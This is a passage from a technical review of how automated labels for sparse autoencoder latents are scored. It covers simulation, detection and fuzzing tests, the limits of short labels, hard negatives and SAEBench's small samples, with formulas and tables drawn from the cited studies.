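Fuzzing and detection scores stop improving once the explainer is about as strong as Llama 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human labelers did no better, and the agent built by Parkhamchuk and Payne did no better than a single pass. Either the labels are already close to the best possible, or the tests can't detect improvements.

If the labels are already nearly as good as they can be, the remaining failures come from the latents. Stronger explainers should then gain little on any sound test, different explainers should fail on mostly the same latents, and better SAEs should raise scores even with the same explainers. Parkhamchuk and Payne lean toward this view, though they call their evidence weak. In their comparison, the agent's scores and the pipeline's correlated at 0.81. The best average score among the three methods was 92% for latents where a single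 token accounts for at least half of the activation, but 77% for those where no token accounts for as much as a tenth.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that training an SAE with better latents can raise label scores and make it almost irrelevant which model writes the labels. Qwen2.5-32B first wrote labels for the 100 most important latents in a Pythia-1.4B SAE, and Mistral Small 24B scored them. The scorer ranked an activating excerpt above an inactive one 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the two models swapped roles, the figure was 67%. The researchers then trained another SAE after removing the single direction that carried most of the variation in the activations. For the most important latents in the new SAE, the figures were 73% and 74%. However, the same change lowered scores for SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

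If the tests limit the scores, better labels should score higher on other tests while fuzzing and detection scores stay flat. Several results above fit this prediction. Human labels matched the models' labels on fuzzing but beat them on simulation. Han and colleagues' agent nearly doubled generative accuracy but improved predictive accuracy much less. A detection test with random inactive excerpts would hardly distinguish a label about "can't" from one about all negative contractions, because few of those excerpts contain any contraction.

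The experts' low scores on the 27 latents also fit this second explanation better. If the latents themselves had limited the scores, the experts' careful labels should have scored about the same as the automated ones, but they scored 16 points lower. Higher scores were also possible. Parkhamchuk and Payne wrote a simple script that tried several labeling strategies for each latent and kept the highest-scoring label. It beat both the pipeline and the agent, though keeping the highest score would have inflated the gain somewhat.

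The two explanations can both be true of the same SAE. For a latent that fires on one phrase, a short label may already be complete, so a stronger explainer couldn't improve it. For the latent that fires on "Hates" in film titles, GPT-5's label was wrong and a much better one existed. Even the trained explainer's average generative accuracy is below 50%, which means that most texts written from its labels fail to activate the latent. The score alone doesn't measure how many of those failures a better label would prevent.

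## What is lost when a label must be one short phrase

Even a strong explainer has to fit its findings into the format the prompt allows. The prompt in EleutherAI's pipeline includes instructions to keep the label short, summarize patterns instead of giving examples of tokens, avoid listing possible interpretations, and put the label on one final line. In another common prompt, which Boggust and colleagues used as a baseline, the explainer completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find", which assumes there is one main thing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, asked for one sentence of at most 15 words, without words such as "often" or "rarely".

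Such rules keep labels readable and discourage the explainer from hedging with several guesses. They also make some real patterns hard to describe.

### Patterns that don't fit

The table lists five kinds of detail that a short label tends to omit. The latent for tokens ending in "u" comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, and the weekday latent comes from Boggust and colleagues. The other examples appeared in earlier sections.

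| Detail omitted | Short label | What the latent does |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Buffers | Also fires on "buff" and "Buffy" |
| Exception | Negative contractions | Fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't" |
| Condition | The word "stop" | Fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
| Spelling rule | Short substrings | Fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Strength | Days of the week | Fires weakly on "Monday" alone, strongly on a weekday in a sentence |

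An explainer can miss a pattern even when a short label would describe it. For example, the explainer missed the pattern "tokens ending in 'u'". Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute this to the difficulty current models have with spelling patterns when given only a few examples.

The more common an omitted alternative is, the more it lowers a label's score. Suppose a label correctly describes a share p of a latent's activating excerpts, misses the rest, and never matches an inactive excerpt. On a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, it scores (1 + p)/2, so it passes a threshold t if p is at least 2t − 1. If a latent responds equally often to two unrelated subjects, a label for one of them scores 0.75, which passes at 0.7 and fails at 0.8. If the split is 90 to 10, a label for the more common subject scores 0.95, so the latent counts as labeled even though the label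 misses a tenth of its activating excerpts.

A label's details about activation strength may not affect its score at all. Zhang and Wang invented 80 latents with known rules and wrote two labels for each. Both labels correctly described when the latent was active, but one swapped the situations that produce strong and moderate activation. A test that ranks excerpts by activation strength scored the correct label higher for all 80 latents. Tests with yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22, because both labels imply the same answers.

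### When a longer label scores worse

In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison of automated and expert labels, the pipeline labeled one latent "The phrase 'so far'", and that label scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the latent, scored 59%.

The short label's omissions can't have mattered much here. On a balanced test, a score of 97.5% means the label missed at most 5% of the activating excerpts, so covering the other phrases could add at most 2.5 points. Any excerpt that contains "so far" also fits the fuller label, so a scorer that applied the fuller label correctly should have done about as well. Most of the 38-point drop therefore probably comes from the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5. The detail about individual words may have caused its errors, since detection is about whole excerpts.

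Another expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it was accurate in manual tests. Scores this far below chance suggest that the scorer systematically misread the label.

A label's wording can affect its score even when its meaning stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased labels and scored each version. Consistent differences between latents explained 82% of the variance in detection scores for Pythia and 93% for Apertus, but only 24% and 27% in fuzzing scores.

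Researchers could test whether the phrase is too short or the scorer is the problem by giving both labels to a stronger scorer. They could also split the fuller label into "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and count an excerpt as a match if it fits any of the three. If the fuller label's score recovers, the scorer was the problem. The "so far" latent counts as labeled either way, because the unlabeled share is calculated from each latent's best score. But a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring label would keep the less complete one.

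For another latent, the pipeline wrote an 89-word label listing weekday markers and time-range tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered it technically correct but too impractical to pass, because they wanted one or two brief sentences. A person replaced it with a 14-word label about temporal information in formal event announcements. The new label is broader, so it could match excerpts on which the latent is inactive. Of the 19 labels the two researchers judged inadequate, three were unclear or too wordy. Without the brevity requirement, the failure rate among the 50 labels would fall from 38% to 32%.

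Human readers can also do better with short labels. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts structured and prose labels for 12 GPT-2 latents and asked them to write phrases that would activate each latent and one similar phrase that would not. Participants did as well or better with the structured labels for 9 of the 12 latents. Across the study's SAEs, the structured labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the prose labels. One prose label, for a latent active on "expected to", mentioned anticipation and prediction, and a participant wrongly took these to be required. For the weekday latent, however, the short label led people to write single words such as "Monday", which activated it only weakly.

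The structured language has symbols for alternatives, sequences and contexts, so even a short label can include "or" and "only when". It has no symbols for exceptions or strength. Labels for later layers needed more components on average, so a fixed length limit probably loses more information there.

### Several labels for one latent

A pipeline can also write several labels for each latent. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of activations for each latent or neuron and grouped them by meaning into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster and wrote a short label for it. The method always produces five labels, so a latent with a single concept gets five similar ones.

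To test a label, Gemini wrote ten texts that included the labeled concept. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the latent or neuron more strongly than a random control text does. The table gives averages for about 60 latents or neurons per model. The single labels come from earlier methods.

| What the labels describe | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Single label |
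|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For neurons, the best of the five labels scores much higher than the single label, but taking the highest of five scores inflates the result. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. On average, a neuron's own five labels scored no better than the single label. For SAE latents, even the best of five scored no better than the single label.

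SAE latents may have less to gain because they mix fewer concepts. The five labels for a Gemma latent were more alike than those for the other models. The test may also be a poor fit for latents, because it averages activations over long texts and the published formula gives no credit for ties. A latent that rarely fires will often tie at zero on both texts, which counts against the label. This could explain why the Gemma average fell below 0.5.

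None of these scores tests the five labels together, because the scorer never uses the whole list to predict when a latent is active. Kopf and colleagues don't report how many latents fail with one phrase but pass with several, and that number can't be calculated from the averages. Parkhamchuk and Payne's check of 50 labels is a rough guide. Seven labels failed because they were too broad or too narrow, so if longer labels help only in such cases, they could fix at most 14% of that sample.

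### Whether a list should count

Even when a list is accurate, there is a case for counting the latent as a failure. Zhang and Wang argue that latents should be atomic interpretable units, meaning basic parts that an explanation can refer to without dividing them further. Ideally, each latent matches one concept and each concept one latent. Their framework has five requirements:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
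- Every relevant concept has a latent.
- No latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- No latent is permanently inactive.
- Only a few latents are active on any one input.

One of their examples is a latent that fires on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. "Socrates or Los Angeles" would be an accurate label, but a researcher who saw the latent fire still wouldn't know which was present. *SAEVerbalizer* applies a similar standard when it has a model judge the quality of latents and their labels. The prompt allows comma-separated labels only if the terms describe "one unified local property".

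A different SAE can sometimes separate the concepts. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an ordinary SAE in which one latent covers both baked cookies and browser cookies, and another covers three uses of "let". An SAE trained with a penalty on latents that can be broken down further has a separate latent for each use of "let". Labeling the mixed latents with a list of their concepts would make them look like successes.

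The single label "the word 'cookies'" might describe the mixed latent, so whether a latent needs several labels depends partly on whether a label may name words or only meanings. The prompt that Kopf and colleagues used forbids quoting words from the excerpts, which would rule out a label such as "The phrase 'so far'".

Zhang and Wang also tested whether their 15-word limit on labels lowered scoring accuracy. For 2,240 latents from 28 SAEs, they raised the limit to 30 and then 60 words. The explainer often exceeded the 15-word limit, so the average label grew only from 23 words to 29 and then 35. The scorer's accuracy at ranking three excerpts by activation strength rose from 57.3% to 58.9% and then 60.2%, where guessing would give 16.7%. However, the explainer was given only the 20 strongest excerpts for each latent, so it had little evidence of weaker patterns to put in a longer label.

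### Charging for length

The main objection to longer labels is that a long enough list can describe anything. Testing on new excerpts prevents a label from succeeding just by quoting the exemplars, but a list of enough common subjects could still match many of those excerpts.

One solution is to penalize long labels. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey define the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to transmit it, and prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal explanations. They apply this principle to SAEs themselves, but it can also be used to compare labels that differ in accuracy, by adding each label's length in bits to the number of bits needed to correct its errors.

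Suppose a test has 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts, and each word in a label takes ten bits, enough to choose among about 1,000 words. If a latent responds equally often to two subjects, a label for one of them leaves 50 active excerpts among the 150 that it doesn't match. Identifying those 50 takes about 138 bits. A five-word phrase for the other subject takes 50 bits, so it is worth adding.

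For the "so far" latent, a label that misses five active excerpts needs about 29 bits of corrections. Adding "thus far" and "to date" takes at least four words, or 40 bits, so the shorter label gives a lower total. On a test ten times as large, the corrections would take about 290 bits, and the longer label would give the lower total. An item that matches only one excerpt saves at most about eight bits, but each word takes 10, so listing individual cases always increases the total.

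*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the description length of an explanation into two parts, one for its structure and one for interpreting its components. A short label that the scorer misreads, such as the one about nonstandard grammatical words, may therefore need a long description to interpret.

A fair comparison between single phrases and lists would use the same latents, exemplars, explainer and number of attempts for both formats. It would score each list as a whole, on new excerpts that include hard negatives, with a scorer that can apply both formats. Lists of the same length written for other latents would serve as a control. Researchers could then plot the unlabeled share against label length and count the latents that pass only with a longer label.

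Existing comparisons of label formats vary more than the format. Boggust and colleagues kept the same explainer and scorer, but they gave the explainer 10 exemplars for structured labels and either 5 or 20 for prose labels. For GPT-2 XL, Kopf and colleagues compared five labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro with a single label from GPT-4, so both the explainer and the number of labels differed.

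## How simulation, detection and fuzzing score a label

Paulo and colleagues compare five ways to test, on new text, whether a label matches what activates its latent: simulation, detection, fuzzing, embedding scoring and surprisal scoring. The methods differ in how much compute they need and which mistakes they catch, and their results for the same latent often differ.

### Predicting the activation at every token

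Simulation is the oldest of the five, and Bills and colleagues used it in 2023 on GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads the label and an excerpt, then predicts how strongly the latent is active at each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √[Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (p_t − p̄)²]

The sums run over every token t in the test, and ā and p̄ are the averages of a and p. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing scores about 0.

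Suppose a latent's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 6 and 2 have a correlation of 0.94 with these activations. Predictions of 0, 8, 0 and 0, which put the activation one token too early, have a correlation of −0.33. A scorer that correctly identifies which excerpts activate a latent can therefore still get a low score because it picks the wrong tokens.

Latents are active so rarely that a few random excerpts would contain almost no activations to predict. Researchers usually mix the excerpts that have the strongest activations with random ones, which keeps the test small but favors labels that describe only the strongest activations. Broad labels can also score well. EleutherAI gave the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer that predicted activation on every "stop" could still get a high correlation, presumably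 because few random excerpts contain the word.

### Yes-or-no answers

Paulo and colleagues argue that a good label should simply separate text that activates the latent from text that doesn't. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so predicting whether it is active captures most of the variation in its activations.

Scorers are also poor at predicting how strongly a latent activates on the tokens where it is active. In a later post, EleutherAI had Llama 3.1 8B rate the strength of latents known to be active on a token, using only their labels. The ratings correlated at 0.16 to 0.21 with the real strengths. A high simulation score therefore probably means that the scorer found the active tokens, not that it predicted the activation strengths well.

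In detection, the scorer reads five excerpts at a time. Each excerpt has the same chance of activating the latent, regardless of the other four, so the scorer can't answer by elimination. Detection is more forgiving than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the active token.

In fuzzing, the scorer judges marked tokens, and some of the markings have to be wrong. In its 2024 version of the test, EleutherAI took seven activating excerpts from each tenth of the activation range. It marked the active tokens in five and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other two. The scorer failed badly on the wrongly marked excerpts, and EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard for it. A scorer that accepts wrong markings will also pass labels that fit an excerpt's subject but not its active tokens.

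The score for either test is a share of correct answers, but the calculation has to allow for the mix of excerpts. EleutherAI's 2024 detection test had 50 activating excerpts and 20 others, so a scorer that always answered 1 would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating excerpts marked active + share of other excerpts marked inactive)

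A scorer that always gives the same answer gets 0.5, whatever the mix.

### Ranking excerpts without asking for an answer

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and ranks excerpts by their similarity to it. To make the comparison, a model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each excerpt into its own list of numbers. The score is the probability that a random activating excerpt ranks above a random inactive one, which is called the area under the curve (AUC). Paulo and colleagues also tried an embedding model with 7 billion parameters, but it didn't significantly improve the scores.

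Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes an excerpt easier to predict. A base language model, which has learned only to continue text, computes the probability of excerpt x after reading the label z, and again after reading a stock label z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The gain from the label is

gain(x) = log P(x | z) − log P(x | z₀)

A good label should produce larger gains on activating excerpts than on inactive ones, and the score is again an AUC.

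The table gives the median score of randomly assigned labels on each test and the cost of testing 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each. Llama 3.1 70B is the scorer for simulation, detection and fuzzing.

| Test | What the scorer predicts or ranks | Random labels | Input tokens per latent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tokens at once | Activation strength at each token | −0.02 | 104,900 | $3,600 |
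| Simulation, token by token | Activation strength at each token | −0.02 | 496,900 | $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are right | 0.51 | 19,600 | $676 |
| Detection | Whether the excerpt activates the latent | 0.51 | 17,000 | $588 |
| Embedding | Similarity of excerpt and label | 0.51 | 4,000 | about $50 |
| Surprisal | Probability of the excerpt given the label | not reported | not reported | not reported |

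The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt, but providers of the best closed models did not offer these. A researcher using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had to run the simulation one token at a time, which would have cost about $219,000.

Even with detection, testing a label on 100 excerpts costs roughly 30 times as much as writing it, so researchers have a strong reason to use small tests.

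### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues ran all five tests on the same 800 labels, from four layers of the 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They also had people rate 81 labels on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a description of the active tokens. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the labels.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
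|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 | |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree well because both depend on finding the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal also agree well, since both depend on the excerpt as a whole. Detection uses whole excerpts too, and it is closer to embedding and surprisal than to simulation.

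Tests with these correlations can still give different results for many latents. Suppose each test's pass mark is its median score, so each test leaves half of the latents unlabeled. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, fuzzing and simulation would give different results for about 22% of latents, and detection and simulation for about 35%. Two unrelated tests would differ on about 50%. Requiring a label to pass both fuzzing and detection would leave about 62% of latents unlabeled, while accepting a pass on either would leave about 38%.

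Some of the disagreement comes from the model that does the scoring. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama 70B as the simulator on a smaller set of 100 latents, simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Agreement also varies between experiments. EleutherAI's 2024 post reports no correlation between fuzzing and detection for GPT-2 labels that the explainer wrote from random exemplars.

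Fuzzing agrees best with the human ratings, but its lead is uncertain. With 81 labels, the 95% interval around its 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the figures for simulation and detection. The rating scale also has no option for a label that fits the text but would fit plenty of inactive text too, so the ratings are weak evidence about overly broad labels.

Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing the least reliable of these tests. They had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini label the same latents, and Gemini Flash scored both sets of labels. Stable differences between latents explained 75% of the variance in detection scores for Pythia and 85% for Apertus. The figures were 57% and 44% for simulation, and 30% and 13% for fuzzing.

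If only 30% of a score's variance is repeatable, it can correlate with anything else at no more than about 0.55. The fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, so they must have been more repeatable than that, probably because the tests used many more excerpts.

The tests may also differ in ways their names don't show. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a prediction for each token, but their published prompt has the scorer give one number for each text.

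### Labels that pass one test and fail another

The latent whose label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It is active on "is needed" in a sentence about Magento, an online-shop platform, and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". When those words were marked, the scorer correctly accepted both sentences.

Without the markers, the scoring model rejected both activating examples, although nearly every English sentence has a verb that could fit the label. It accepted others that don't activate the latent, including one in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". Such mistakes outnumbered the correct answers, so the detection score is below chance. At a pass mark of 0.8, this latent counts as labeled under fuzzing but unlabeled under detection. The detection result is more useful,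 because the label hardly narrows down where the latent is active.

Simulation may be too strict in another case. One label describes web addresses that contain query parameters, the part of an address that requests specific data. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the median for Llama 70B's labels is 0.29. In fuzzing, the scorer accepts marked pieces of web addresses and rejects other marked text. In simulation, it has to predict which pieces of the address activate the latent, which the label doesn't specify. A reader who wants to know what kind of text the latent responds to would probably find the label good enough.

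A label can score high on simulation and low on embedding, or the reverse. One label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scores 0.73 on simulation because the scorer correctly picks out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. It scores only 0.43 on embedding because that sentence has little in common with a description of conjunctions. Another label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scores 0.74 on embedding but 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences mention motion, but the scorer picks the wrong words in them. In one sentence, it picks "waited" and misses "to close down".

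Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test for this reason. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label describes the right tokens but not the context they need. If detection is high and fuzzing is low, the label probably describes the right kind of text but the wrong tokens. A better label may exist in both cases, so neither pattern is good evidence that the latent has no describable meaning.

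### Stronger scorers

Paulo and colleagues also gave the same labels to three scorers. The table shows medians, with the reported ranges in brackets.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

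Simulation is the only test on which each stronger scorer did better. The median simulation score rises by about a quarter from the 8B model to Claude. Fuzzing and detection scores improve from the 8B model to the middle scorer but not from there to Claude, which is consistent with yes-or-no answers being an easier task. However, the 8B model's fuzzing and detection figures may have been copied by mistake from the comparison of explainers. Its simulation range differs from the one in that comparison, so the simulation result is more reliable.

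Claude's detection scores are more spread out than Llama 70B's, which the medians don't show. Claude would therefore fail more latents at a low pass mark and slightly fewer at a high one. Assuming that scores are evenly spread between the quartiles, a pass mark of 0.63 leaves 25% of latents unlabeled with Llama 70B and about 34% with Claude. A pass mark of 0.85 leaves 75% unlabeled with Llama 70B and about 72% with Claude. One possible reason is that a stronger scorer applies good labels more accurately and is less likely to score a poor label too highly.

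A pass mark therefore has a clear meaning only for a particular scorer. EleutherAI found that different scorers' results correlate, and suggested estimating a calibration curve between them. By the medians in the table, a detection score of 0.70 with the 8B model would correspond to about 0.74 with the 70B model.

### When activating text is rare

About half of the excerpts in a balanced test activate the latent, but very few do in ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using some label marks 90% of the activating excerpts as active, along with 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, which is above almost any pass mark.

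Now suppose the latent is active in 1 of every 1,000 excerpts. Among 100,000 excerpts, 100 activate the latent, and the scorer marks 90 of them. It also marks 4,995 of the 99,900 others. Of the 5,085 excerpts it marks, only 90, or about 1.8%, activate the latent.

In general, if a latent is active in a fraction π of excerpts, and the scorer marks a fraction s of those and a fraction f of the rest, the share of marked excerpts that are right is

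precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Many latents are active in fewer than 1 in 1,000 excerpts. A latent that fires 200 times in 10 million tokens is active in at most about 1 in 1,560 excerpts of 32 tokens, and precision at the same error rates would be about 1.1%.

For half of the marked excerpts to be right in the original example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, which would raise the balanced accuracy only from 92.5% to 95%. A test with 100 inactive excerpts couldn't confirm such a low rate, because even a perfect result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 inactive excerpts without a mistake. At the detection prices above, that would cost about 18 cents per latent, compared with 0.6 cents for 100 excerpts. Hard negatives can expose an overly broad label with far fewer excerpts.

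A label's simulation score depends on how often the latent is active in the test text. If a scorer made yes-or-no predictions, marking 90% of active tokens and 5% of inactive tokens as active, its correlation with the latent's activity would be about 0.85 when half of the tokens were active and 0.12 when one in 1,000 was. A label can therefore score much higher on a mix of top and random excerpts than on ordinary text.

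EleutherAI's later post shows the effect with real labels. For each excerpt, Llama 3.1 8B read the labels of about 50 latents that were active on the last token and 1,000 randomly chosen latents that were not, and judged whether each was active there. It recognized 42% of the active latents and rejected about 90% of the inactive ones. The AUC was fairly high at 0.82, but the F1 score, which combines the share of active latents found with the share of positive answers that are right, was only 0.24.

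The full SAE has 131,000 latents, so a 10% error rate would mark about 13,000 inactive latents as active, along with about 21 that are active. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 positive answers would be right. Counting only answers given with more than 99.9% confidence didn't solve the problem, because about 170 latents would remain, and they would include an active one only 1% of the time.

Llama 70B was barely better, recognizing 44% of the active latents. Giving the 8B model each label's fuzzing score helped more, raising its rate to 58%. The fuzzing score is evidently informative about whether a label can be trusted, but a passing score doesn't mean the label is accurate enough for this task.

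How much low precision matters depends on what the label is for. EleutherAI wanted to replace the SAE's encoder with a language model that reads labels, which low precision makes unworkable. A researcher who sees a latent fire and then looks up its label needs to know how often the label fits the text when the latent is active. In the example above, that is 90%, however rare the latent is.

### Fourteen excerpts per latent

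Many comparisons of SAEs use the automated test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which resembles detection but is much smaller. The test samples 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes and collects their activations on 2 million tokens of the Pile, in passages of 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini writes a label for each latent and then judges 14 new excerpts: the two with the strongest activations, two drawn with a preference for stronger activations, and ten random ones.

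Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the score as a formula:

score = (1/M) × (number of excerpts on which the judge is right)

Here M is 14. SAEBench uses ordinary accuracy, not balanced accuracy, so the baseline for guessing isn't 0.5. If none of the ten random excerpts activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10/14, or 0.71. A label that fits half of the four activating excerpts and none of the others scores 12/14, or 0.86, on average. On a balanced test, it would average 0.75. With a pass mark of 0.8, the label would usually pass on SAEBench and fail on the balanced test.

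SAEBench reports the average score and sets no pass mark. The average varied little when Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on one Gemma 2 2B SAE with different random seeds. It was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. When every run used the same 1,000 latents, the average was 0.846 and the standard deviation was 0.002.

The scores of individual latents are much less certain than the average. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.002 in an average over 1,000 latents implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 for each latent, or nearly one answer in 14. Using only 14 excerpts can cause a larger error. If the judge has a probability a of being right on each excerpt, the standard error of the score is √(a(1 − a)/14), which is 0.08 for a = 0.9.

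A latent needs 12 correct answers out of 14 to reach a pass mark of 0.8, because 11 give only 0.79. The table uses the binomial distribution to compare how often a latent would miss that mark on this test and on a test of 200 excerpts.

| True accuracy of the judge with this label | Fails with 14 excerpts | Fails with 200 excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 16% | under 0.1% |
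| 0.85 | 35% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 94% |
| 0.70 | 84% | over 99% |

More than a third of latents with a true accuracy of 0.85 would count as unlabeled, even though 0.85 is above the pass mark. Another error is that 28% of latents with a true accuracy of 0.75 would pass.

These errors don't cancel out in the unlabeled share. Suppose 800 of 1,000 latents have a true accuracy of 0.90 and the other 200 have 0.70. With a pass mark of 0.8, the correct unlabeled share is 20%. The small test would fail about 127 of the good latents and 168 of the poor ones, giving an unlabeled share of 29%. Sampling more latents wouldn't help, because the same fraction of each group would still be misclassified.

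Larger tests would remove nearly all of this bias, but testing all 1,000 latents on 200 excerpts each would take 14 times as many answers from the judge. A researcher could keep the number of answers about the same by giving the larger test to only 70 randomly chosen latents. The estimated share would then have almost no bias and a standard error of about five percentage points, whereas the estimate from the small test on all 1,000 latents is about nine points too high.

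## Test examples that make labels look better than they are

A detection test can show that a label is too broad only if some of the inactive excerpts fit the label, and random excerpts seldom do. One latent studied by He and colleagues responds to text about the Dart programming language. Neuronpedia's label for it is about web development instructions, and texts that a model wrote from this label didn't activate the latent. The label could still do well on detection, because it roughly fits the Dart excerpts and hardly any others. If 1% of random excerpts are about web development, a test with 100 inactive excerpts will contain about one of them, and a wrong answer on it lowers balanced accuracy by half a percentage point.

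A label that names a token but leaves out the context it needs has the same advantage. Suppose a label fits every activating excerpt, and a share h of the inactive excerpts resemble them closely enough to fit it too. Its balanced accuracy is then

1 − h/2

When the inactive excerpts are chosen at random, h is close to 0 and the label scores almost 1. The score would fall below a pass mark of 0.8 only if more than 40% of the inactive excerpts were close matches. Even so, random inactive excerpts are common. Karvonen and colleagues use them, as do Kim and colleagues.

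### Hard negatives from neighboring latents

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to find hard negatives without reading any text. Hard negatives are excerpts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. Latents with similar decoder directions tend to respond to related things, so the test uses excerpts where a latent with a similar direction fires but the latent being tested doesn't. For the Dart latent, these might include code in another language.

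For each latent, the test used up to 50 activating excerpts, 50 random inactive ones and up to 50 hard negatives. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B alternated as explainer and scorer. The scorer rated each excerpt. The table shows AUCs averaged over 100 randomly chosen active latents per SAE.

| Model the SAE was trained on | Qwen labels, random negatives | Qwen labels, hard negatives | Mistral labels, random negatives | Mistral labels, hard negatives |
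|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

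Scores fall for every model and both explainers when hard negatives replace random ones. Qwen's labels lose nearly 40% of their margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Mistral's lose about 30%. The models also become harder to tell apart. With Qwen's labels, their average scores range from 0.72 to 0.83 on random negatives but only from 0.64 to 0.71 on hard ones.

Hard negatives can also change the outcome of a comparison. On random negatives, Qwen's labels with Mistral as scorer do better than Mistral's labels with Qwen as scorer, by 0.035 on average. On hard negatives the two pairings are level, so the apparent advantage was only in rejecting unrelated text.

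The study's modified SAEs, trained without the direction that dominates the activations, showed a similar pattern. For the 100 most important latents in GPT-2, the change raised the AUC of Mistral's labels from 0.67 to 0.72 on random negatives, but on hard negatives the AUC went from 0.63 to 0.62. Qwen's labels for the same SAEs improved on hard negatives, from 0.41 to 0.63. The modification may still help, though the evidence depends on which model wrote the labels.

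A label can score low on hard negatives without being too broad. Two latents with similar directions may divide one concept between them in a way that no short phrase could describe. Text that activates one would then fit the other's label, and a scorer that applied the label correctly would be marked wrong. People and models can also find fine distinctions difficult in general. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), picking out an excerpt that activated a latent slightly more or less strongly than the rest was close to guesswork.

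### Answers hidden in the construction of the test

Random negatives make the test easy for a scorer that reads the label, and a scorer could pass some test sets without reading it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, mostly for an SAE trained on GPT-2. A typical test has 20 activating excerpts and five inactive ones, each 17 tokens long.

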